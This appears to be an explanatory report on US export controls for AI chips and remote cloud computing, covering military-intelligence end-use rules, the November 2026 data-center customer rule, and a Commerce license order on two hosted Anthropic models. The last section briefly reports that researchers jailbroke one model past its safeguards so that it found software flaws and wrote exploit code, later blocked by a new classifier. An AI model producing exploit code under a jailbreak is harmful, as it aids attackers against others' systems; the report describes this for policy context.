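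The replacement was slow to appear. Reuters had reported in April 2025 that officials were considering replacing the three groups with agreements with individual governments, and that they might cut the low-volume exception from about 1,700 H100s to 500. In March 2026 it reported on a draft under which exports of 200,000 or more chips could depend on foreign investment in American data centers or on security guarantees. Later that month, Commerce withdrew a draft rule on AI chip exports from review by other agencies. Both reported plans would have kept some kind of worldwide system, with more room for bargaining like that in the Gulf.

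The unenforced rule stayed in the EAR. BIS had still not formally rescinded it by the middle of 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The lack of a formal rescission caused the dispute over whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licenses. It also led Senator Elizabeth Warren to ask the Government Accountability Office for its ruling on the May 2025 announcement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

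The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the worldwide license requirement on November 19, 2026, a year and a half after the announcement. The same rule imposed new license requirements on the five diversion hubs and on data centers with Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, it also deleted ECCN 4E091 and some of the license exceptions, but kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

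The manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the direct product rule both remain useful under the new system. Chips going to Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam now need a license, but the exception lets qualifying electronics assembly factories there receive them without an application each time. Without the rule's worldwide scope, the new control on data centers might not apply to an H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to Norway, even if a Chinese company were renting it.

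BIS did not keep a similar reach over AI models. The direct product rule for model weights depended on entry 4E091, which is gone, so the rule no longer applies to anything. An American developer can normally install a closed model on a server in Warsaw without a license, however many operations it took to train.

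## When does renting out computing count as a military end use?

A foreign military can use advanced chips without importing them. If a Norwegian company buys 1,000 H100s and rents them out over the internet, a contractor in Beijing can use them to train a model for an intelligence unit while the chips stay in Norway. Until November 2026, whether such a rental needed a US license depended mainly on its purpose and on whether the people involved knew it. The rules on military purposes still apply alongside the newer control on data centers.

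### Why BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export

BIS (2009), an advisory opinion written in answer to a company's question, concluded that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, because providing the service does not involve shipping or transmitting goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality, and was not the exporter if the customer exported the results of a computation. It did have to check any controlled software or manuals it sent to help the customer use the service.

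BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server sends data and gets results but never receives the program, so no software is exported.

Chip sellers still had to follow the export rules, but a company that lawfully owned chips could generally rent them to a Chinese customer without a license, however many the customer used. By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had seen credible reports of Chinese companies using data centers abroad that contained chips subject to the EAR. It asked cloud providers what customer checks it should require, but did not yet impose any. *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count* (Hamamoto, 2026) quotes the bureau's reply to a commenter that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response".

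In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access directly, but the bill stalled in the Senate. That April, the House committee on competition with China described restrictions on using such chips through the cloud as "non-existent", according to Hamamoto. This was an overstatement, because BIS had warned in 2009 that an American provider would need a license if it knew its service would directly assist certain weapons programs, and it has since extended that restriction to military intelligence.

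### Military and military-intelligence uses

The EAR have separate rules for military uses in general and for military intelligence.

Section 744.21 is BIS's general rule restricting certain "military end uses" and "military end users." A military end use includes building an item into a weapon or other controlled military equipment, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or repair such equipment. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and most government intelligence agencies. They also include any person or company whose work is intended to support a military end use, such as a private shipyard that designs frigates for the Chinese navy.

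Section 744.22 covers fewer organizations. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. BIS names some of them, including the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and Russia's GRU. Unnamed organizations can also qualify in the listed countries, but elsewhere the rule covers only those BIS has named.

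A military-intelligence end use involves developing, operating or maintaining military equipment that supports one of these organizations. The seller also needs a license if the item is for the organization itself, even if, for example, the Intelligence Bureau wanted an H100 to translate newspapers.

The two sections cover different countries, and neither matches the arms-embargo list:

| Countries | Military use (744.21) | Military intelligence (744.22) | In D:5? |
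|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, Russia | Any item | Any item | Yes |
| Burma, China, Venezuela | Certain items | Any item | Yes |
| Cambodia | Certain items | Any item | No |
| Nicaragua | Certain items | Not covered | Yes |
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria | Not covered | Any item | Yes |
| The other 12 D:5 countries, including Haiti and Iraq | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |

BIS can change the countries named in these sections without waiting for the State Department to change its embargo list, which is why Cambodia could leave D:5 and remain under both sections. Likewise, a country newly under embargo would not automatically come under either section.

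For China, section 744.21 requires a license only for items on a separate list in the EAR. If an item needs a license for another reason and is going to a Chinese military user, BIS applies a presumption of denial. Section 744.22 also carries a presumption of denial, but it covers every item subject to the EAR, including gaming cards too weak to fall under 3A090.

### How the rules reach services by Americans

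These two sections apply to exports, reexports and transfers of items, while Section 744.6 applies to what "US persons" do. That term includes US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized in the United States and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the country.

Under section 744.6, US persons need a license to support military-intelligence uses in the countries listed in section 744.22, or to support certain nuclear, missile, and chemical or biological weapons activities. "Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit one of these uses, according to PocketLaw's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*.

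An American cloud company can therefore need a license for a rental even though it exports nothing. An American engineer at a Norwegian cloud company can need one too, although the company is not a US person. Both can need a license whether or not the chips are subject to the EAR.

In 2018, Congress directed the President to control Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services. BIS added these activities to Section 744.6 through its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The section's current wording is also broader than it was in 2009, when a service had to "directly assist" a weapons program to be covered.

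BIS's proposed rule *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have extended the restrictions to Americans' support for ordinary military end users, military production and other intelligence agencies. Without that change, section 744.6 would not prohibit an American company from renting computing to a Chinese tank designer whose work had no link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The State Department's separate rules on military services might prohibit the rental.

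### The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS explained how these controls could apply to AI training. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it described three activities that may need a license:

- Supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.
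- Changing the use or user of chips already in a data center, knowing that the new user will train models for such a company.
- Providing a service as a US person, knowing that it may assist such training.

Training a model for a Chinese company required a license only if the person training it knew that it would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese retailer, for example, could still rent chips in Norway to train a shopping assistant.

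BIS's examples all involved training a model, but section 744.22 can also cover running a finished one if the work is for a military-intelligence user.

The guidance also referred to companies from any D:5 country, but the military-intelligence rule covers only nine of those 22 countries. For a company in Haiti, which is not one of the nine, a license would be needed only if the model was for a weapons program or for another country's military intelligence.

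#### What counts as knowledge

Knowledge includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a provider can have knowledge without a signed contract with an intelligence unit. Section 744.22 also covers mixed purposes, because it applies if an item is intended "entirely or in part" for a prohibited use.

Law firms thought the guidance increased the risk for companies that had not asked enough questions. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that the guidance, though not a regulation, gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger a license requirement. This is partly right, because after May 2025 a provider could hardly claim to be unaware that Chinese customers might train models for military use. But BIS had said only that access to chips had the "potential" to enable such uses, not that there was a high probability that any particular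 customer had a military client. A prosecutor would still need evidence about that customer.

It is also unclear how much of the 2009 opinion survived. BIS called the new statement an "update to previous advisory opinions" but did not withdraw the earlier one. The two are compatible if renting out computing is not in itself an export but becomes a controlled transfer when it changes what the chips are for. A provider could object that it still owns and operates the chips and that their use is still cloud computing. BIS could answer that the military purpose is decisive. The dispute continued into the November 2026 rule, where Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable".

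#### Which checks BIS recommended

BIS published a separate list of red flags and checks the same day. One check is whether a data center has the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Data centers at or above that size call for additional review because they may be able to supply large amounts of computing to train models for countries of concern. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run nearly 8,000 of these chips, excluding power for cooling.

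This check can show that a data center is big enough for serious training, but not what its customers are doing. For that, BIS referred companies to its general guidance on knowing their customers. Some of the older warning signs are easy to apply to cloud computing, such as a customer that refuses to explain what a model is for, or a furniture company that wants to train one on radar images.

Failing to make proper checks may increase the penalty for a violation, according to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*. BIS also said it could add foreign companies to the Entity List, even if they had broken no rule, for training models for companies from D:5 countries if those models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

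### An example from Norway

In September 2025, a mapping company in Shenzhen asks to rent 1,000 H100s from a Norwegian cloud provider for three months to train a model that recognizes objects in satellite images. At typical efficiency, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, close to the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The provider's chips are subject to the EAR even though they are in Norway. It should ask who owns the customer, whether the customer is acting for someone else, what the model will do and who will receive it. It should also ask whether any of those people work for armed forces, intelligence agencies or weapons programs. What it learns determines what it has to do:

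| What the provider learns | What follows |
|---|---|
| The model will map crops for insurance companies, and their contracts support this | The military-intelligence rule requires no license |
| The model is for "government clients" that the customer refuses to name | This is a red flag that the provider must resolve before going ahead |
| The model is for a shipyard that builds warships | This is a military use but not necessarily military intelligence, so the result may depend on section 744.21 and its list of items |
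| The customer advertises ship tracking to naval reconnaissance units and admits that this model is part of that work | The provider has knowledge and needs a license, which BIS will probably refuse |

Refusing to ask questions would not protect the provider. But if the provider asks sensible questions, checks the documents and receives convincing lies, it probably does not have knowledge.

Suppose the crop-mapping job begins lawfully, but six weeks later the customer asks for help retraining the model to recognize warships for a Chinese naval reconnaissance unit. On BIS's reading, the retraining is a transfer that needs a license because it changes the use of chips already in Norway, even though the chips and the customer are the same. The provider should suspend the work and apply for one. An American engineer on its support team needs a separate license to help, because section 744.6 covers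 the engineer's own services.

The company that sold the chips to the provider has not broken section 744.22 if it knew nothing of this plan, because a violation depends on what the seller knew at the time of the sale. Once it learns of the plan, it needs a license to sell the provider more chips for the same work.

Since November 2026, even the crop-mapping job has needed a license, because 1,000 H100s exceed the computing threshold in the new data-center rule.

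### Can BIS control computing by its purpose?

A rule based on purpose can leave most civilian work unrestricted and also cover cases that other tests miss. If a Serbian company trains a model in Norway for Russia's GRU, neither the company's headquarters nor the chips are in a D:5 country. Section 744.22 still applies because the GRU is a named military-intelligence user.

The main difficulty is that cloud providers often cannot tell what their customers use the computing for. The company that requested the 2009 opinion told BIS that providers could not see which applications their customers ran. A provider can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but training a model to count tanks can look much the same as training one to count tractors.

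BIS could reply that a provider can identify a military client without inspecting its code, because ownership records, sales brochures, public contracts and support requests can all reveal one. This is a good answer for customers who do business openly, but a much weaker one for front companies with plausible civilian projects. Intelligence agencies are more skilled than most customers at setting up such companies.

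When the government knows more than the provider, BIS can use section 744.22 to notify the provider that particular transactions pose an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use and require a license. Section 744.6 has a similar procedure for services. Commerce sent a notice of this general kind to Anthropic in June 2026 about two of its hosted models. A notice removes the dispute over what the provider should have inferred, but officials have to identify the risk first. By then, a customer may already have finished training its model and downloaded the weights.

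Civilian and military research in China are also hard to separate. US officials justify the chip controls partly by China's policy of "military-civil fusion", according to Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023). Under this policy, the government encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the military. Many of the abilities that worry the Bureau of Industry and Security, such as target recognition, also have civilian uses. A company might train a general-purpose model for office work years before an intelligence unit decides to use it.

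Section 744.22 covers a model with both civilian and military purposes, but it is poorly suited to a model that acquires its military purpose later, because the provider may have had no reason to expect that use when it rented out the chips. BIS could treat any advanced model trained for a Chinese company as likely to reach the military. That would prevent more military use, but the license requirement would then depend on where the customer has its headquarters instead of the model's purpose. A crop-mapping company would need a license along with an intelligence contractor.

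In comments on the October 2023 rules, the US-China Business Council, a trade group of American companies that do business with China, told BIS that possible controls on cloud computing were "overly broad" and uncertain. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also advised against restricting American companies that provide cloud computing to Chinese customers. Its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* argued that the most worrying case was a Chinese cloud company with its own data centers abroad, and that the headquarters test already covered that case.

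However, that test does not cover chips that a Norwegian or Malaysian company owns and rents to Chinese customers, and section 744.6 does not apply to such a provider unless US persons are involved. As a result, before November 2026 the main legal limit on these rentals was whether the provider knew of a military purpose. This could stop a provider from working openly for an intelligence agency, but it was a weak limit on the total computing Chinese AI companies could rent.

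## When does an overseas data center need a license because of its customers?

A data center outside the United States can now need a US license for its chips because of who rents them. Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license when the person shipping or transferring advanced chips knows that they will go into a data center and that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule applies wherever the data center is and, in most cases, whatever the work is for, so the Norwegian provider's crop-mapping job for a Shenzhen company now needs a license.

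The new control applies to data centers that are outside countries under US arms embargoes but have customers from those countries. Chips going to the embargoed countries themselves already needed a license. Some early coverage confused the customers' location with the data center's. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as restricting sales to data centers in the embargoed countries.

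The license is for the chips, and BIS still does not treat renting out computing as an export in itself. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has "materially" narrowed its older position on cloud computing but has not entirely abandoned it. Data centers in the United States are therefore unaffected. Chips in Virginia never leave the country, so the Shenzhen company can rent 1,000 H100s there without anyone needing a license under section 744.24.

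### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. They would draw a little under one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS had recommended extra checks on data centers in 2025. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, according to the manufacturers' approximate specifications:

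| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia GB300, per processor | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a provider could rent two full racks to Chinese customers without a license but would need one for three. The threshold will cover smaller and smaller installations as chips improve, unless BIS raises it.

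At typical efficiency, 758 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about four months. They would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have stopped validated data centers from training models for Chinese companies. The new control therefore starts at a much smaller amount of computing. It also applies when customers only want to run a finished model, which the Diffusion Rule would have allowed.

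TPP measures how fast the chips can compute, regardless of how long a customer rents them. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years is under it, despite getting nearly 400 times as much computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions no minimum rental period in its summary of the rule.

BIS also has not made clear whether a provider must add its customers' computing together. It refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in others to computing for "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s from the same data center. Neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they use 15.8 million TPP. The threshold is for "aggregate" TPP, which could mean the total for all Chinese customers or only the total for each one. A cautious provider would combine the two firms' use until BIS clarifies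 this.

### Which chips and which kinds of access count

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers both tiers of advanced chip in 3A090, the computers in 4A090 and the related ".z" items, along with associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090, and chips below the 3A090 thresholds. A data center full of H20s, which Nvidia designed to stay below them, would not need a license under this section.

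Access can be direct or indirect. If the Norwegian provider leases 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to the company in Shenzhen, the provider is still giving that company access. BIS also included computing provided "for" a company. This seems to cover a contractor in Oslo that trains a model for a Chinese client, even if the client never logs in to the servers.

The wording is harder to apply to a hosted model. A Chinese company that sends a model enough queries to keep 800 H100s busy is, in a sense, using those chips. But it cannot choose which program the chips run, and a provider could argue that it is selling answers rather than computing power.

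**Linked data centers.** BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several connected sites. If the Norwegian provider gives its Shenzhen customer 500 H100s in Oslo and 500 in Bergen, and the two sites work as one system, the customer has 1,000. If the sites are entirely separate, each is below the threshold.

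Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing they provide to customers from Macau and D:5 countries separate from the rest. In a shared pool, software may send a customer's work to any free chip, which makes it hard to show how much computing that customer could use. A provider that sets aside 700 H100s for its Chinese customers can show that they have access to no more than those 700.

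**Changes after delivery.** If a provider had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips but later signs one, it needs a license before giving that customer more than 12 million TPP, because BIS treats the change as a transfer. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get the license, even if they had no part in the original sale. BIS had applied similar reasoning to military uses in its May 2025 guidance, but the regulation itself now covers a change of customers.

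For covered US-origin items, section 744.24 does not allow the EAR's usual exemption for foreign-made products with little US content. For example, if a German company builds a computing system in which American chips make up 15 percent of the value, the section still applies to the chips when someone sells the system to a data center with large Chinese customers.

License requirements based on a data center's customers also apply to American cloud companies. The exclusion that lets Google equip a data center in Malaysia without a license applies only to the requirement for the five diversion hubs. If Google planned to provide 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese AI company, it would need a license under section 744.24.

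### License review and the 90-day deadline

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. This gives Chinese companies a better chance of renting chips abroad than of buying them. For example, Alibaba faces a presumption of denial if it applies to buy 1,000 H200s for a data center in Singapore, but if a Singapore company applies to buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba, BIS reviews the application case by case.

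There is a reasonable case for this difference. A provider can cut off a customer who turns out to work for the military, and a customer who never has the chips cannot smuggle them into China. But a customer that has already downloaded the weights of a model it trained can keep them, so cutting it off would only stop it from training the next one.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing to such customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, not just apply for one. Nvidia said approval of its H200 sales to China had taken more than half a year. If BIS is equally slow with data centers, some will have to suspend a large customer or miss the deadline through no fault of their own.

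Under the rule, a data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company in Johor that plans to triple in size, because it needs a steady supply of new chips. The threat is weaker for a company that already has all the chips it wants, though it would still eventually need replacements.

### Why BIS uses headquarters and volume

Under the military-intelligence rule, a provider has to find out what its customer's model is for. Under section 744.24, it has to find out how much computing the customer gets and where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The provider's own records show the amount of computing. The headquarters can be difficult to establish when a company has hidden owners. Company registers, contracts and payments often reveal a parent, but they seldom show what someone will do with a general-purpose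 model two years later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) main reason for the control is that this much computing can train or run advanced models that can support military and intelligence work. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. BIS does not have to show that a particular customer intends any of these things.

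The other reason the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives is consistency. Chinese companies already needed a license to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, and BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of that requirement. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. The argument is strong for computing power, because a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns.

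The drawback of the simpler test is that it covers many customers who pose little danger. A provider needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese drug company that will use them to study proteins. It also needs one to serve a bank in Beirut, because Lebanon is in D:5. BIS reviews applications case by case and can approve both, but the customers have to wait.

The new test also misses some dangerous customers. A Chinese intelligence unit could rent 500 H100s without reaching the threshold, and a contractor for Russia's GRU could have its headquarters outside the D:5 countries. BIS still needs the military-intelligence rule to cover both.

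### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

After the headquarters test took effect in November 2023, Chinese companies could no longer freely buy the best chips through foreign subsidiaries, but they could still rent them from companies in countries such as Malaysia.

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, became the best-known example. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that it supplies computing to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. It is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

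Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in chip deals. If all of that money went to chips at $40,000 each, it would have paid for 300,000, about 400 times the number of H100s the new threshold allows.

Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese companies was generally lawful at the time, and Section 744.24 closes off much of that business. It adds little to the law against sending the same chips to China without a license, which was already illegal and which BIS could already punish if it found out. The new license requirement for chips entering Malaysia and Singapore is more relevant to that smuggling.

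Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) similarly asks how much of the diversion problem BIS could have solved by enforcing its existing rules better. BIS at least learns from a license application who the customers are before the chips arrive. But if BIS cannot check afterward that the chips are still in the building, a dishonest company can describe one set of customers on the form and serve another.

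*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Huang. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing, but BIS does not name Megaspeed as the cause, and the idea was much older. BIS had asked for comments on cloud computing in 2023, and *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported on August 31, 2026, that the United States was considering restrictions on remote use. The government is also unlikely to have written 132 pages of regulation in the few days after Huang resigned.

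### Were earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster says that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects with customers from Macau and D:5 countries. If a seller needed a license for chips it delivered in 2024 and didn't have one, it could still face penalties, and General Prohibition 10 could make it risky for others to service or resell those chips.

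BIS describes the older requirement as covering chips exported "for" entities with a headquarters or parent in a D:5 country. On a broad reading, that could include chips a Malaysian company bought to serve a Chinese customer. Wiley takes the opposite view, saying that before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have needed a license.

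For ordinary rentals, the providers have the better argument. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support them. In 2023, BIS said it was still considering how to regulate remote access, which it is unlikely to have said if a license requirement already existed. It has also now given existing data centers 90 days to get licenses, which is easier to explain if many of them had not needed one before.

BIS has a stronger case when a provider built a data center for one Chinese company. If the company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and contracted for all of their computing time over their expected life, the provider would formally own the chips, but the deal would closely resemble a purchase by the Chinese company, and such a purchase already required a license. BIS would need evidence about each contract to show this resemblance. A general statement that earlier rentals were illegal would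 not be enough.

### Can customers split their work to stay under the threshold?

A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. It would have 3,500 chips, more than four times the threshold, but each provider would be below the threshold. If splitting the work among providers didn't slow it down, the developer could perform about 10^25 operations in three months, roughly three times as many as DeepSeek needed to train V3.

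Chips that train a single model have to exchange results constantly, and dividing them among distant buildings makes those exchanges much slower. Developers can have the sites communicate less often, but this complicates training and can make it less efficient. Connecting the five sites might also make them linked data centers. If the providers didn't know that the developer had connected them, they would probably lack the knowledge that section 744.24 requires.

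Splitting work across sites is much easier when the developer only wants to run a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and answer different users' questions without exchanging data. Generating training data and testing many small versions of a model can be split the same way. The threshold is therefore better suited to stopping large training runs than to limiting the total computing that Chinese companies can rent for other work.

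A developer can also divide its orders among companies that appear unrelated. BIS partly addresses this by requiring data centers and chip sellers to look for direct and indirect ownership by people in Macau and D:5 countries. A provider that sees three new customers with the same address, each renting 700 H100s, should investigate. But it cannot easily tell whether one of its customers is also renting from a competitor.

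BIS could respond by lowering the threshold or by counting everything a customer rents worldwide. A lower threshold would require licenses for more startups and universities. A worldwide count would work only if providers shared information about their customers or reported it to BIS, and would make the rule considerably more intrusive. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, so BIS may still change them.

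### The exemption for commercial recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which companies such as online retailers and social media firms use to predict what a person will want to buy, watch or read. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. Without the exemption, a Chinese company that runs a shopping or video app abroad might have needed licensed computing to recommend products and videos to its users.

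The exemption applies to renting. If ByteDance buys its own H100s to run TikTok's recommendations in Brazil, the sale still needs a license because of where ByteDance is headquartered. If a Brazilian data center buys the chips and rents them to ByteDance for the same purpose, section 744.24 does not require a license, but the separate rule for chips going to Brazil does.

To rely on the exemption, a provider has to know what a large Chinese customer is doing with the chips it rents, which brings back some of the difficulty BIS had avoided by using headquarters and volume. The same H100s can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night, and some newer recommender systems use neural networks similar to those in language models. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for recommendations could move 1,000 of them to other work without the provider noticing.

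Providers can reduce this risk by installing the recommender system themselves, limiting the customer to approved software or writing a right of inspection into the contract. A company that sells a complete recommendation service can do this fairly easily, but one that rents out bare servers usually cannot, because its customers expect to run whatever they like in private.

BIS's security reasoning is also open to question, because the agency lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI yet exempts the systems that decide what people see on social media. BIS could fairly defend letting Chinese apps operate by saying that its concern is the production of false material, and that the apps would recommend videos abroad with or without American chips. Those arguments are a weaker reason to set no limit on the computing the apps can rent.

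### The cost of checking customers

Before November 2026, a chip seller dealing with an ordinary Norwegian cloud company mainly had to know about that company. The seller now also has to consider who the company's customers are and who owns those customers. Bureaucracy Times notes that a data center's customers may come to matter as much for compliance as where the hardware is sent.

Fairly few customers are large enough to reach the threshold alone. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 759 H100s would cost about $13 million a year. A provider that sells at this scale normally negotiates a contract and checks that the customer can pay, so asking about the customer's ownership then should add little work. The work is harder to justify if providers have to count all of their Chinese customers together toward the threshold. A cloud company might then need to know the ultimate parent of every startup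 that rents eight chips, in case the small accounts together exceed 12 million TPP.

A provider with 30 employees may have to hire a law firm for this work, which large American cloud companies already have staff to do. The cheapest response for a small provider is to turn away any customer who appears to be Chinese, including companies well below the threshold and Chinese-owned businesses that only need a recommender system. BIS would receive no license applications for these customers, so its licensing records would not show that they had been turned away.

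### How China and Singapore responded

On November 17, China's Foreign Ministry called the new restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is China's usual term for American laws that govern what foreigners do outside the United States. The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry said what the measures would be.

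The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. When a Norwegian company rents chips in Oslo to a company in Shenzhen, neither party is American and nothing enters or leaves the United States. Washington claims jurisdiction based on the American technology behind the chips, as BIS has done for its chip controls since 2022. That claim can now also affect the owner's choice of customers long after the sale.

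China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It announced broad controls on them in October 2025, then suspended the controls as part of its trade truce with the United States. The new rule put some strain on that truce. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on Thursday, the day the rule took effect.

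Singapore's response was milder. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), two ministries said they "do not condone" companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. That plainly covers smuggling, but it is less clear what it means for a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers when this was legal and now has until February to get a license.

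## How did Commerce put a worldwide license on two hosted AI models?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed a license before exporting or releasing two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Both models were hosted, which means they ran on their provider's computers and customers sent requests over the internet without ever receiving the weights. BIS had long treated this kind of service as outside the EAR.

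### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations, which used it to defend their systems.

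Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

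Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He required a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The requirement covered deemed exports, so it also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

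US citizens and permanent residents are not "foreign persons" under the EAR, so they could in theory have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to do so, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

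### How Commerce restored access

Commerce relaxed the license requirement in two steps, beginning on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the approved users as US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

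The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if Commerce was mainly worried about who could use the underlying model, because it could vet a short list of Mythos users but not the whole public.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions. A license was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

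Spencer Fane lists three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic in the June 30 letter:

- It would look for security risks and address them.
- It would work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models.
- It would tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic said in its own announcement that it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and that it stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised computing power and staff for joint research.

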